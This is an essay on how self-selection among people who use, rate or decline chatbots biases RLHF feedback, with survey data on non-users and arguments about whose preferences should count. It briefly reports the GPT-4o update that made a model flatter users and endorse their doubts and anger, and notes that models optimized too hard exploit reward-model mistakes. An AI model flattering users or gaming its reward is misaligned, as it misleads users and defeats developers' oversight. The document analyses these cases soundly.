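# Who declines AI assistance, and how self-selection skews the feedback that trains and evaluates AI models

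## Where alignment feedback comes from and where people drop out of it

Companies that build AI chatbots train them in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict text, much of it from the web, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but gives it no settled way of treating users. Then the developer shapes the model's behaviour. Much of this work relies on human judgment, drawn from people's conversations with the model, ratings of its answers, choices between two answers, and replies to surveys. Alignment feedback is any human signal that a developer uses to shape or test how an AI model behaves.

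Giving alignment feedback is voluntary. Most of the people in the data chose to use an AI product or to take paid work judging one. Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether they enter the data. It can produce selection bias, which is a gap between what the data show and what the target population would show, caused by who entered the data. The target population is the people whose preferences the developer wants the feedback to represent. If the people who stay away would have judged the answers just as the participants did, their absence only makes the sample smaller. Otherwise, the size of the bias depends on how many people are missing and how differently they would have judged.

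### How a judgment becomes a behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version in which a person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and marked one as better, marked them as equal, or reported being unable to compare them. The researchers left the "unable to compare" responses out of their database.

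At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to build InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. They worked in three steps:

1. Hired contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the language model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. These rankings are preference data: records of which of two or more answers a person preferred. The researchers then fitted a reward model to them, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
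3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. The third step ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model in place of the contractors' judgments. Labelers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves.

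A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns choices into scores. It gives each answer a hidden score, r, and makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take two blood-pressure tablets after missing one. Answer A is long and reassuring, while answer B tells the person in two lines to ring a pharmacist. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how often one will beat the other. Training a reward model reverses the calculation, starting from the recorded choices and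 searching for the scores that make them most probable.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics, that comparing two answers can reveal only the difference between their scores. Adding ten to both scores leaves the predicted choice unchanged. A person who finds both answers unacceptable, or who thinks no machine should advise on medication, therefore cannot push both scores down. They can pick the less bad answer, declare a tie if the screen offers one, or leave. Lambert makes the related point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer.

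The formula also gives each answer one score for everybody. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the usual abstraction assumes a fixed probability that one answer beats another and treats disagreement between raters as noise. The paper reports that available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers, the label and often a timestamp, but don't reliably include rater identifiers. An analyst can count the 73 votes for the long answer and the 27 for the short one, but usually can't find out whether the 27 came from older people or from people who seldom use AI. The datasets also have no rows for people who never took part.

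In the last step, a penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, which was trained to imitate examples. Without the penalty, a model optimized too strongly for the reward model's score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty limits how much a skewed reward model can change the language model's behaviour, but it cannot supply the preferences missing from the feedback, because the earlier version also learned from hired people's examples.

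Developers have since changed this method. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparisons, so the question of who made them remains. Other methods take rewards from AI models acting as judges, or from automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is unknown, but developers still use human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes "preference selection" in the work of its crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning.

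### The channels

Developers get alignment feedback by six main routes. A rater is anyone who judges model answers through any of these routes, whether a user, a volunteer or a paid worker.

- Usage logs are the stored record of what users typed and what the model replied. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train that model on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, subject to their privacy settings. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 adds a much narrower group, its own employees using internal versions.
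- Products also collect judgments directly. A user can press thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, or choose between two answers that appear side by side.
- Public voting sites put the same choice to any visitor. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and developers watch its rankings.
- Paid raters compare answers as a job, following detailed written instructions. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. The work is expensive: a small contract runs to around half a million dollars.
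- Volunteer datasets hold conversations or judgments that people have given, unpaid, to a shared collection.
- In surveys and public-input exercises, a researcher or developer asks people what they want from AI models, or what rules the models should follow. A person can take part without ever having read an AI model's answer.

Several of these routes supply feedback for both training and testing, so the same people can be missing from both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that left it flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Before launch, the company tried the update on a small number of users, tracking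 thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The episode shows that a test using the same kind of feedback as the training can miss what the training got wrong. It does not prove selection bias, because OpenAI's account offers no evidence on which users give ratings.

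### Where people leave

Maureen, a hypothetical retired nurse, distrusts chatbots. If she were offered the two answers about the missed tablet, she would immediately pick the short one. Her opinion can fail to reach a developer at five points.

The simplest is that she never uses AI, so she is missing from the logs, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and probably the voting sites. Suppose twenty people like her had joined the hundred raters in the example and all had chosen the short answer. The long answer would still have won, with 73 of 120 comparisons, but the fitted difference in scores would have dropped from 1 to about 0.44, and training would have favoured it much less strongly.

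Maureen is a decliner, someone who could use an AI tool but chooses not to, either in general or for particular tasks. Her neighbour would like to try one but has no suitable phone and reads little English, the language of the only app he knows. He is excluded, meaning that cost, skill, language, age rules or a ban by an employer or school keeps him out, whatever his wishes. The file of comparisons looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Cheaper access or a translated app might bring the neighbour in but would not reduce Maureen's distrust.

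Research on technology distinguished people who decline a technology from people who are shut out of it well before chatbots. In *Beyond The User* (2009), Satchell and Dourish identified six forms of non-use, including active resistance, disinterest and disenfranchisement, in which whole groups are shut out. They objected to treating every non-user as a future user who is merely late. A developer who makes that assumption will expect the gap in the data to close by itself. An Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), similarly divides people who do not use chatbots into those who do not know of them or cannot work them and those who prefer to avoid them or see no use in them. These groups are harder to separate in practice, because both wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability, and a person who has never managed to work a chatbot may well say that she never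 wanted one.

Satchell and Dourish also describe displacement, where one person uses a technology on behalf of others, as when the owner of a village's only telephone passes on messages. Maureen's daughter might ask a chatbot the tablet question for her. The log would then contain Maureen's problem in her daughter's words, and any thumbs up would come from her daughter.

Now suppose the daughter persuades Maureen to use a chatbot to draft letters to the council, but Maureen still never asks it anything medical. This partial use is the second way people drop out of the feedback, and it is easy to overlook because she now counts as a user. Her conversations contain nothing on the subject she knows best. The medical questions in the log come from people willing to ask a chatbot medical questions, and so do any ratings of the answers. A developer could still have this problem on particular tasks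 even if every adult in the country were a customer.

Next she changes her privacy settings to stop the developer from training on her chats. This is a data opt-out, which lets her keep using the tool. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that individuals can opt out for new conversations, that Temporary Chats are not used for training, and that training on data from business products is off by default. Someone who uses ChatGPT only through an employer's business account may therefore be missing from the training data without having chosen to opt out. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that after a user opts out, earlier chats remain in models that the company has already trained or begun to train.

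When people do nothing, the default setting determines whether their chats can be used for training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes Anthropic's move from opt-in to opt-out consent for consumers. The chats available for training used to come mainly from people who had made the effort to opt in, but now they come from everyone who hasn't opted out. A wary retired nurse might well be among those who opt out.

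Opting out also doesn't keep every conversation out of training. If Maureen presses thumbs down on a bad letter, OpenAI may train on that entire conversation despite her setting. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* likewise allows the use of chats that a user submits through the feedback buttons, and of chats flagged for safety review, which may be used to train models for its safeguards team. So the only data from a person who has opted out may be a conversation that annoyed her or one that was flagged.

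More probably she never rates anything, which is the fourth exit. Maureen's silence could mean that the letter was fine, that she never noticed the buttons, or that she gave up and wrote it by hand. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, warns against inferring what people think from what they do without allowing for their circumstances. In its example, an academic who writes long peer reviews may have more expertise than a colleague, or just more free time. Counting only the ratings leaves Maureen out, but a developer who treats her silence as approval is guessing.

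The remaining routes are paid rating, volunteer projects and surveys. They do not require Maureen to have used a chatbot, so in principle they could still reach her and others who dropped out at any earlier point. But somebody has to ask her, or she has to come forward, and the Stanford slides describe the choice of whom to ask as a value judgment, even if it looks technical. Ouyang and colleagues hired mainly through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Maureen has no reason to be registered with either. Had she applied, she would have faced a screening test that partly measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers. A nurse with firm views on medical answers might have failed it. The developer makes these choices, so they are not self-selection, but they can still produce selection bias.

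Someone who declines AI assistance can still ignore a letter inviting her to a study of AI assistants. She may refuse because of the same distrust the study is meant to measure. If so, sending the letter to more people will bring in more replies, but not many more from people like her.

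## Deciding whose preferences the feedback should represent

Whether Maureen's unanswered letter biases the data depends on whose preferences the developer set out to measure. Imagine a town of 1,000 adults. 600 use chatbots, and 73% of them prefer the long, reassuring answer about the missed tablet. Another 250 would use a chatbot that suited them better, and 40% of them prefer the long answer. The last 150, including Maureen, don't want to use chatbots at all, and only 20% of them prefer it. A developer who collects ratings from a fair sample of the 600 will find 73% support for the long answer. That figure is right for users, but the true figure is 63% for users and would-be users together, and 57% for all adults. The same ratings therefore have no selection bias, a bias of 10 points or a bias of 16 points, depending on the target population.

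Neither the ratings nor social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, can settle which target is right. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define what a reward model estimates as the probability that a person drawn at random from the target population prefers one answer to another. Their theorems take that population as given. An election has an electoral roll, so its voters are known in advance. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that preference training has no equivalent, and that its raters may not represent the general population.

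Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the legal term "standing" for having one's views included in the process that sets an AI system's behaviour. Baum argues that designers can't leave the system to work out who should have standing, because any procedure for deciding who counts must begin by counting somebody. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A developer who never discusses standing has still made a choice, since the target population becomes whoever sends in the most feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), a study of what happens when models learn from politically one-sided audiences, objects to leaving a model's political character to "the accidental composition of user populations".

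### Three candidates

Current users are the obvious choice because they have to live with the results, such as answers that are too long. They also know what they are judging, whereas someone who has never used a chatbot may picture one from a film. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written wishes for AI behaviour and caution that recent media coverage and familiarity with AI probably influenced the answers. Five respondents cited Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

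A developer who chooses to represent present users must still decide how much weight to give each one. In a log of conversations, one person who chats fifty times a day counts as much as fifty people who chat once. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) work out what a single model should aim for when its users disagree. Their natural candidate is the average of the scores that different people would give, with each person weighted equally, and they write that any other weighting needs a strong justification.

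The case for counting potential users is that past design decisions helped determine who the present users are. In the Stanford slides' peer-review example, an AI assistant that learns mostly from the academic with more free time serves the busier colleague badly, so the colleague stops using it and supplies no more data. A survey of the remaining users would then find them content. A company that wants to grow also has a commercial reason to count the people it has put off, because they are potential customers.

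Nobody can list all the potential users, because who counts as one depends on a product that does not exist yet. Maureen's neighbour, who wants a chatbot but has no suitable phone and little English, is clearly a potential user. Maureen is not, on present evidence, and Satchell and Dourish's warning against assuming that every non-user will eventually adopt a technology applies to her. One workable rule would be to include people who can name a change that would lead them to use the product.

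The broadest option is to represent everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. A woman who refuses every chatbot may still find that an employer has used AI to screen her grandson's job application, or that her local paper prints text a model wrote. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that helps doctors take clinical notes. The patient never uses the model, but any mistake it makes goes into the patient's record. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, treat feedback from everyone affected as the ideal. Where a developer can't ask everyone, they suggest choosing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect or appoint others to give feedback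 for them.

Political theorists call this idea the all-affected principle and have argued over it for decades. As Fung and Gray (2024) state it in *The All-Affected Principle*, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw awkward consequences. Each decision might need its own electorate, and people who paid more tax might deserve more say. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl applied the principle only to governments, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend it to other bodies, including companies, and it covers AI developers only in that extended form.

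### Should people who refuse a product help to shape it?

People who firmly decline to use chatbots have little basis for judging the answers, and counting their preferences could make the answers worse for users. For the same reasons, a brewery doesn't ask teetotallers how bitter its beer should be. In the imaginary town, adding the 150 firm decliners cuts support for the long answer from 63% to 57%, although none of them will read it. On a closer question, they could reverse the result. They would gain nothing from this, because a change of tone won't win over someone who objects to chatbots as such, and they can already avoid a chatbot they dislike by not using it.

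Being affected by a decision does not always entitle a person to a say in it. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice may change all their lives, but none of them gets a vote on it. Widely used software affects almost everyone to some degree, so giving a vote to everyone affected would mean consulting most of the planet on every design decision. Governments also represent non-users. Some theorists hold that only people subject to a state's coercive power are owed a democratic say. On that view, someone who declines to use AI and dislikes what chatbots do to society should lobby for a law, and the company does not have to include her preferences in its data.

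This objection is correct about the bitterness of beer but not about drink-driving, because staying sober does not protect a pedestrian from a drunk driver. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) makes this distinction using the economic concept of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. An AI system is directly aligned if it does what its operator wants, and socially aligned if it also takes account of the benefits and costs for everybody else.

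The length, layout, humour and warmth of a response mostly affect the person reading it, so users' preferences may be enough to decide them. Other decisions largely affect third parties. A chatbot that is good at changing its users' votes affects everyone governed by the result. A user may paste in a neighbour's medical letter without the neighbour's consent. If a model explains how to make a poison, the person at risk is someone other than the user. User ratings are a poor guide to these harms because they come from the people who got what they wanted. Baum makes the point with self-driving cars. One study found that programming alone could change a car's energy use per mile by 13%. A car that learned how to drive from its occupants' preferences would tend to save them time while worsening the air for people outside, whose preferences would not count.

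The same distinction limits what non-users can claim. The Stanford slides follow the economist Amartya Sen in separating preferences about one's own outcomes from "nosy" preferences about other people's choices. Maureen's wish to keep her hospital records away from an AI model concerns her own life. Her wish that her daughter should get curt answers is nosy, and a developer can ignore it. Warren's reply to the marriage case is similar. Warren bases people's claim to a say on their essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives, and the claim grows with how deeply a decision affects them. Giving rejected suitors a vote would override a person's interest in governing their own life, which the principle exists to protect.

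Warren also argues that people can have a say without having a vote, so giving a say to everyone affected need not mean polling the planet. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence, such as requiring decision makers to review the effects on people who are not taking part. They also describe a modest use of the principle, which is to investigate when a decision harms people who have no influence over it. Legislation can set outer limits to protect non-users, but a reward model scores countless answers that no statute covers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats limits on what users can get an assistant to do to non-users as the bare minimum. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in favour of "broad bounds set by society", with users choosing within them.

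One remaining difficulty is that users' preferences about style can affect other people. About 15% of the respondents in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study mentioned how human a model should seem. Of those, 57% wanted it human-like and 33% did not, a few of them because it might replace human relationships. One person's taste for a warm companion is their own business, but if millions of people share it, their friends and families might have less company. The Stanford slides include collective harm of this kind as a possible reason to override users, along with a warning that "community standards" may turn out to be the habits of the dominant group.

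Counting everyone equally can also give too little influence to the people with the most at stake. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) includes kidney allocation among its test cases for combining preferences. In a poll of all adults, patients waiting for a kidney would barely affect the result. Giving them extra weight would break the rule of anonymity, under which two voters can swap ballots without changing the result, and Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI developers should follow that rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes instead that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate standards suited to the AI system's social role. For dangerous help, such as answers about poisons, this looks better than ratings, because non-users have a strong claim to influence the rules and could do so without comparing pairs of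 answers.

### The preference that a comparison leaves out

If the developer decides to count Maureen and she agrees to rate answers, she still cannot record what she most wants, which is for no AI to handle the question. The Bradley-Terry scores were 2 for the long answer and 1 for the short one. A third score can represent asking a pharmacist instead, with no AI involved. It might be 0 for a keen user and 5 for a decliner. Both people favour the long answer over the short one to the same degree, but if offered the long answer or no AI, the keen user would choose the answer 88% of the time and the decliner 5%. Comparisons between AI answers never use the third score, so the developer could collect a million of them and still be unable to distinguish these two people.

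Some gaps in comparison data are easier to close. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two are enough under mild conditions. A second comparison still doesn't help represent Maureen's preferences if every option on the screen is an AI answer.

Some real rating instructions let a rater reject both responses. Those for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgments, include the option "Neither response is valid" but reserve it for egregious faults. If both responses did what the prompt asked without a critical error, the rater must pick one. A rater who rejects both must begin the written explanation by stating that one response is as unhelpful as the other. That statement would misrepresent Maureen's view if she found the answer about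 the tablet perfectly helpful but believed that no machine should have given it.

Free-text answers give people more room to respond, though the wording of the question can still limit what they say. The survey behind Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, which assumes the model will be used. Even so, 18% opposed the model influencing users or being biased, and some asked it to leave decisions to the human. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), where participants designed their own ways of correcting a model, one envisioned a guide that would prompt users to consider when the model was likely to be useful.

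The direct remedy is to ask people on the rating screen whether they would rather have no AI involved. An American survey question about electric cars, which Shirali and colleagues reanalyse, offered a similar option by letting people answer that they would not buy a vehicle at all. The rating screen should ask this separately rather than list "no AI" among the candidate answers, because Shirali and colleagues show that under a standard training method the ranking of two answers can depend on how often a third appears beside them. In one of their examples, raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two, and more data would not have corrected it.

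Training can make only limited use of the reply. It can teach a model to send people to a pharmacist, but it can't remove the model from a hospital that has installed it. Maureen's refusal therefore has to reach whoever decides where to use the model.

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three tiers of control over a model's behaviour: national or international limits, then the provider's rules, then the user's settings. Similarly, the population that feedback should represent can differ from one decision to another.

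| Decision | Target population | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length, tone and layout of ordinary answers | Present users, each counted once | The results fall mainly on the reader |
| Languages, reading level, ease of starting | Potential users, including excluded people | Present users have already got past the obstacles |
| Persuasion, other people's privacy, dangerous help | Everyone affected, mainly through agreed rules | The people harmed may not be users |
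| How AI works within a clinic or school | Patients or pupils and staff, with more weight for those most affected | They cannot easily avoid the results |
| Whether to use AI for a task at all | Everyone the task affects, through a direct question | Comparisons between AI answers cannot record a refusal |

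## Who declines AI tools and what reasons they give

Maureen is invented, but people like her are common. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 51% never use a chatbot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). The share was 34% among people aged 18 to 29 and 77% among those aged 65 and over.

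Pew now recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses, so people can't sign themselves up, and it surveys both users and non-users. This makes its surveys much better evidence on non-use than anything a chatbot company could gather from its own customers. But only 12% responded to the recruitment surveys, and after further losses the cumulative response rate was 3%. Pew weights the answers to match national figures on age, education, how often people use the internet and several other traits. Even after this weighting, the true figure for non-use could be above 51% if people who ignore letters from pollsters also tend to avoid chatbots.

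### What has changed since 2024

The share of American adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. In 2026 Pew asked all adults whether they had used one, but in 2024 it asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) therefore recalculates the 2024 result for all adults: 33% had used a chatbot, 38% had not, and 28% had heard nothing about chatbots and so were not asked. A few of that last group might have said yes if asked, but hardly enough to explain a rise of 16 points.

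The question's wording also changed, from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use". Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted as a user in 2024 but probably not in 2026. If anything, the new wording makes the rise look smaller than it was.

In 2026, 13% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots. Assuming that none of them uses one, 38% of adults know about chatbots and don't use them, the same share as in 2024. Nearly all of the net fall in non-use therefore matches a fall in the number of people who had never heard of chatbots. Individuals will have moved into and out of this group, and the new wording adds some lapsed users to the 2026 figure, so the number of people who know about chatbots but have never tried one may have dropped a little, though there is no sign of a fast drop. These figures give little reason to expect the gap in the data to close by itself.

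Doing the same subtraction for each group gives a rough idea of who is uninformed and who is staying away:

| US adults, February 2026 | Never use a chatbot | Have heard nothing about chatbots | Have heard of them and don't use them (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 13% | 38% |
| Ages 18–29 | 34% | 5% | 29% |
| Ages 30–49 | 39% | 7% | 32% |
| Ages 50–64 | 58% | 11% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 77% | 30% | 47% |
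| Lower income | 59% | 20% | 39% |
| Middle income | 51% | 10% | 41% |
| Upper income | 34% | 4% | 30% |

People over 65 are far more likely to be non-users than people in their fifties, but the entire difference comes from people who have not heard of chatbots. They also account for the gap between lower and middle incomes. People who have heard of chatbots but don't use them are less common among better-off adults and adults under 50 than among other adults.

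### Other countries and younger people

Non-use looks even more common in Europe. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey. The figure was 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. National figures ranged from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. Our World in Data puts the sample at about 330,000 people, whom national statistics offices interviewed in person, by telephone or online.

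South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT surveyed 50,750 people in 22,671 households for its 2025 Survey on Internet Usage. According to DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, 55.5% had never used generative AI, down from 66.7% a year earlier. The survey covers everyone aged three and over, so some of those non-users are small children. Use appears to have grown faster in Japan. *個人におけるAI利用*, a white-paper chapter on individuals' use of AI from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that 58.8% of respondents were using or had used generative AI, up from 26.7% a year earlier.

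These numbers can't be used to rank the countries because the surveys define users differently. The Japanese figure includes anyone who has tried a chatbot once, while the European figure leaves out someone who last opened one four months ago. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) uses the loosest definition, any use at all, and finds that a large majority of its respondents meet it. The surveys agree that use is lower among older people. In the British study, age was the most consistent predictor, with use declining as age rose for all five types of use examined.

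AI use among young Americans has stopped growing, according to at least one survey. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 online in February and March 2026. Nineteen per cent never use AI and another 20% use it only once every few months, about the same as in 2025. Gallup's 19% is well below Pew's 34% for adults under 30, probably because Gallup included schoolchildren and asked about "artificial intelligence" in daily life, which is broader than chatbots.

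The young people who never use AI mostly dislike it. Of this group of about 300 people, 59% said that AI makes them angry and 60% that it makes them anxious, compared with 18% and 28% of daily users. Just 2% of the non-users felt hopeful. Using AI might not warm them to it, since Gallup found that daily users were 18 points less likely to feel excited than daily users had been a year before.

### Choosing not to use AI, and being kept from it

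None of these surveys includes a direct question about whether non-users refuse AI or are unable to use it, so this has to be inferred from the reasons they give. The Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, separates the two groups most clearly. Of its 373 non-users, 40.5% lacked the knowledge or skill to use chatbots and 59.5% stayed away by choice. Seven in ten of the first group wanted help understanding and using chatbots. Only 32% of the second group said they had no interest in ever using one, so most of them had not ruled it out.

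Eurostat's figures suggest a larger role for choice. In the EU, 64% of people who don't use generative AI said their main reason was that they didn't need it, and 7% named privacy or security. Another 14% weren't sure how to use it and 9% didn't know it existed, so 23% seem excluded rather than unwilling.

Korean surveys differ on whether non-users mainly lack interest in AI or find it difficult. In the ministry's survey, 49.5% of non-users said they lacked interest or need. About a quarter of non-users in their sixties, and a similar share of those over 70, gave not knowing how to use it as their reason. Lee's (2026) blog essay on refusal and exclusion, *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, adds that 68% of non-users aged 12 to 19 gave lack of interest or need, so the younger non-users look more like decliners. But Lee also cites press reports of another survey from the same year, in which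 63.5% of non-users said that generative AI was hard to learn or that they didn't know how to use it, and 59.2% said that it cost too much. Son, who covered that survey for DigitalToday, reports that 38.9% of respondents had used generative AI. According to Lee, the sample was 4,324 people aged 18 to 72 who go online by smartphone every day. Even in this group, which is comfortable with technology, most non-users cited difficulty. The percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently give several reasons, and that alone might explain much of the contrast with the ministry's results.

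Neither Pew nor Eurostat listed cost, a lack of English, a missing phone or an employer's ban among the reasons respondents could choose. Someone with one of these reasons would have to use Eurostat's "other" box or say that they don't know how to use chatbots, which might lead an analyst to recommend a training course.

School rules and limited access to equipment keep many children from using AI. Gallup found that 74% of American pupils attend a school with a policy on AI, and that 65% of those pupils are allowed to use AI for schoolwork. About half can open AI tools on a school computer. Gallup did not ask the 19% of young people who don't use AI for their reasons, so its data don't show how many of them chose not to use it. They may also be following their parents, since children whose parents don't use AI are far more likely to use it rarely or never.

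Pew asked the non-users in its survey how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Sixty-seven per cent said it was unlikely, including 40% who answered "not at all likely". Another 16% thought it somewhat likely, 5% very or extremely likely, and 12% weren't sure. As shares of all American adults, about 20% think they are not at all likely to start within a year and about 11% think it at least somewhat likely. The imaginary town, with 15% firm decliners and 25% potential users, therefore overstates how many people a better product would bring in. However, respondents were predicting only one year ahead and may change their minds, and some had never heard of chatbots.

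By contrast, *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), a position paper, argues that developers should design and test chatbots with non-users in mind. It reports that many non-users want to use chatbots but struggle to learn new technologies. Judging by Pew's numbers, such people are probably a minority of non-users in the United States, though 11% of adults is still a lot of people. More usefully, the paper reports what they would want help with, including finding their way around a healthcare website and coordinating a relative's care. These tasks seldom appear in the tests developers use to compare models, and a developer who lost only these people as users would overlook the tasks too.

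### How the question shapes the answer

Pew offered its non-users five possible reasons and asked them to rate each one separately:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest in chatbots | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Worry about what happens to their personal data | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Doubt that the answers are accurate | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Not knowing how to use one | 29% | 26% | 55% |
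| Fear of being judged | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Privacy looks like a major obstacle in this table but a minor one in Eurostat's results, where 7% named it. The form of the question probably accounts for most of the difference, though Americans may well worry more about their data than Europeans do. In *Measuring How People Use AI*, a presentation on the design of the EU questions, Attwenger (2024) gives the instruction as "tick one". Respondents had to choose a main reason from a list of five, a limit meant to keep the survey short.

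Spain's results show what happens without that limit. Its national statistics office, INE, publishes answers under the same five headings, but the percentages add up to 207, so people must have been able to choose several. In Spain, 44% cited privacy, security or protection, about six times the EU figure. Another common reason was not knowing how to use the tools, at 43% compared with 14% in the EU, and 25% didn't know the tools existed, compared with 9%. The share who said they had no need for them was almost the same, at 67% compared with 64%. Comparing one country with the whole EU is not a controlled comparison, but national character would not easily explain such a large gap on privacy alongside such a small one on need.

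*Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) describes a survey by Inflection AI, an AI company, of about 100 American adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week. Respondents first explained why in their own words. By far the most common answer was that they had no use for one. One respondent wrote that ordinary Google searches were mostly enough. The same respondents then saw a list of 25 possible reasons and ticked all that applied, choosing 6.2 on average. The most common choice was the environmental impact of AI, ticked by 62%, although barely 7% had mentioned it in their own words. Half ticked concerns about data and privacy, which almost nobody had mentioned unprompted.

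The survey can't establish Kaye's conclusion that the environment is a respectable way of expressing a vaguer distrust of AI companies, though it may be right. The open question asked about last week, and "I didn't need it" is the natural explanation for not doing something last week, even for someone who objects to it on principle. It is also easy to agree with reasons on a long list. With 100 people, each percentage could be off by about ten points, but that is far too little to explain the gap between 7% and 62%.

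Unprompted answers and single main reasons are the better guide to what keeps people away from AI tools, and so to whether they would use a cheaper or simpler product. Ticked objections are a poor guide to that, but they still record opinions about AI. For example, a woman might stay away because she has no need of a chatbot, and also object to what companies do with people's messages. A developer collecting feedback might want to know about that objection even if it had no part in her decision.

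### The reasons one by one

Lack of need or interest is the most common reason in the Pew, EU and Spanish surveys. Irish results are similar. In CSO's *Generative AI*, a release from Ireland's statistics office on internet users aged 16 and over, 54% of those who had not used generative AI said they had no need to. Lack of need or interest also came first in the answers people gave Inflection in their own words, but no similar reason ranked near the top of Inflection's list of 25. This reason is also the least informative, because it can mean that a person looked at what chatbots do and found nothing useful, or that they never looked. Pew's results mix the two, since up to a quarter of the people it asked about their interest in chatbots had never heard of them.

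In the Spanish figures, 76% of non-users with a doctorate said they had no need of generative AI, and only 13% said they hadn't known it existed. Among non-users who had not finished primary school, the figures were 56% and 44%. The people most likely to know about the tools were also the most likely to say they didn't need them, which suggests that for many people this is a considered judgement, though they may be wrong about what the tools could do for them.

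Worry about privacy is common among both users and non-users. Pew found that 71% of all adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Even if every non-user held that view, the other 20 percentage points would have to come from users, so at least two in five chatbot users share it. These users presumably include many of those who switch off training on their chats, so the same concern can keep some people out of the data because they don't use chatbots and others because they opt out of training. In the Irish survey, among people who didn't use generative AI, women were nearly twice as likely as men to cite security, privacy or safety (24% against 13%).

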